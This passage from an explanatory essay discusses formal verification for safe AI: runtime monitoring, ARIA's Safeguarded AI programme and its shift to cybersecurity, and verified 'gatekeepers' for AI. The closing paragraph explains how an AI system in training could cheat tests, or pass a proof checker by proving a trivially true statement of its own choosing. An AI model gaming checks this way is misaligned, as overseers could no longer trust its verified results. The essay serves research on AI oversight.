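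As a further defence, Ammann proposes monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a backup when the world departs from the model. Nine of the 11 faults in the connecting layers made servers crash or hang, which a monitor could easily have detected, but only after the service had failed. Another fault was harder to detect. If Verdi could not open a saved file while restarting, the server treated the file as missing and answered requests as if there had been no activity before the crash. A monitor would have caught this only if it compared the answers with an independent record. Monitoring therefore helps most when it measures the right quantity and detects the problem before harm occurs, as the simplex design requires.

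NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also supports continuous monitoring and updating for the security of AI systems, based on a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Continuous updating means certifying the system again after each change, and Ammann's suggestion of verifying short periods would likewise require a new proof for each period. Both approaches therefore depend on verification that requires few resources.

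Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help formal verification in time, a view that is now partly out of date. AI agents produce proofs about software on a scale that human teams never could. But Dickson was mainly concerned with modelling bodies, minds and societies, and writing proofs faster does not supply the measurements missing from those models.

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, argues for designing systems so that their safety can be verified, rather than trying to verify whatever engineers build. IronFleet is a small example. Its designers accepted a limit on how much data the system could store, which let them prove that every message would fit into a single network packet. Verdi had no such limit, and its servers crashed or stopped responding when messages grew too large.

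### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, was to be the largest public test of these ideas. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed and initially directed it. The original plan was to use advanced AI, with mathematical guarantees, in physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

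In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models to work with its verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools themselves.

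Early in 2026, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. ARIA judged the need for verified software more urgent. The first projects on physical applications, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to continue to their scheduled end.

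Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA changed its plans because of the pace of AI progress, the political outlook and the threat of cyberattacks, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems fail. It does mean that the programme will produce less evidence about them.

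Verification also has a good record in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier programme in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, put verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The components, which included seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by teams of professional hackers. This result covers only the attacks those teams tried and gives no probability of failure. For its own programme, ARIA invited teams that build verified components and teams that try to defeat them, whose attacks could reveal false assumptions that a proof would miss.

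Other work on verification for AI has a similarly narrow scope. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Such a guarantee could keep intruders out of a data centre without requiring a model of how an AI system's advice affects people, but it would not cover the advice.

The revised thesis places the remaining risk where the critics do. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people need to examine these most carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In many projects, people will first have to write the specification, a problem Mike Dodds of the formal methods company Galois discusses in his 2025 essay *Specifications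 Don't Exist*.

AI could write specifications too, but this creates a new risk. Dalrymple argues that an AI system in training would find it much harder to cheat a trusted proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That holds as long as someone else sets the statement to be proved. An AI system that chooses its own statement could pass with a valid proof of one that is always true, like the check in Chapar's photo-sharing program.
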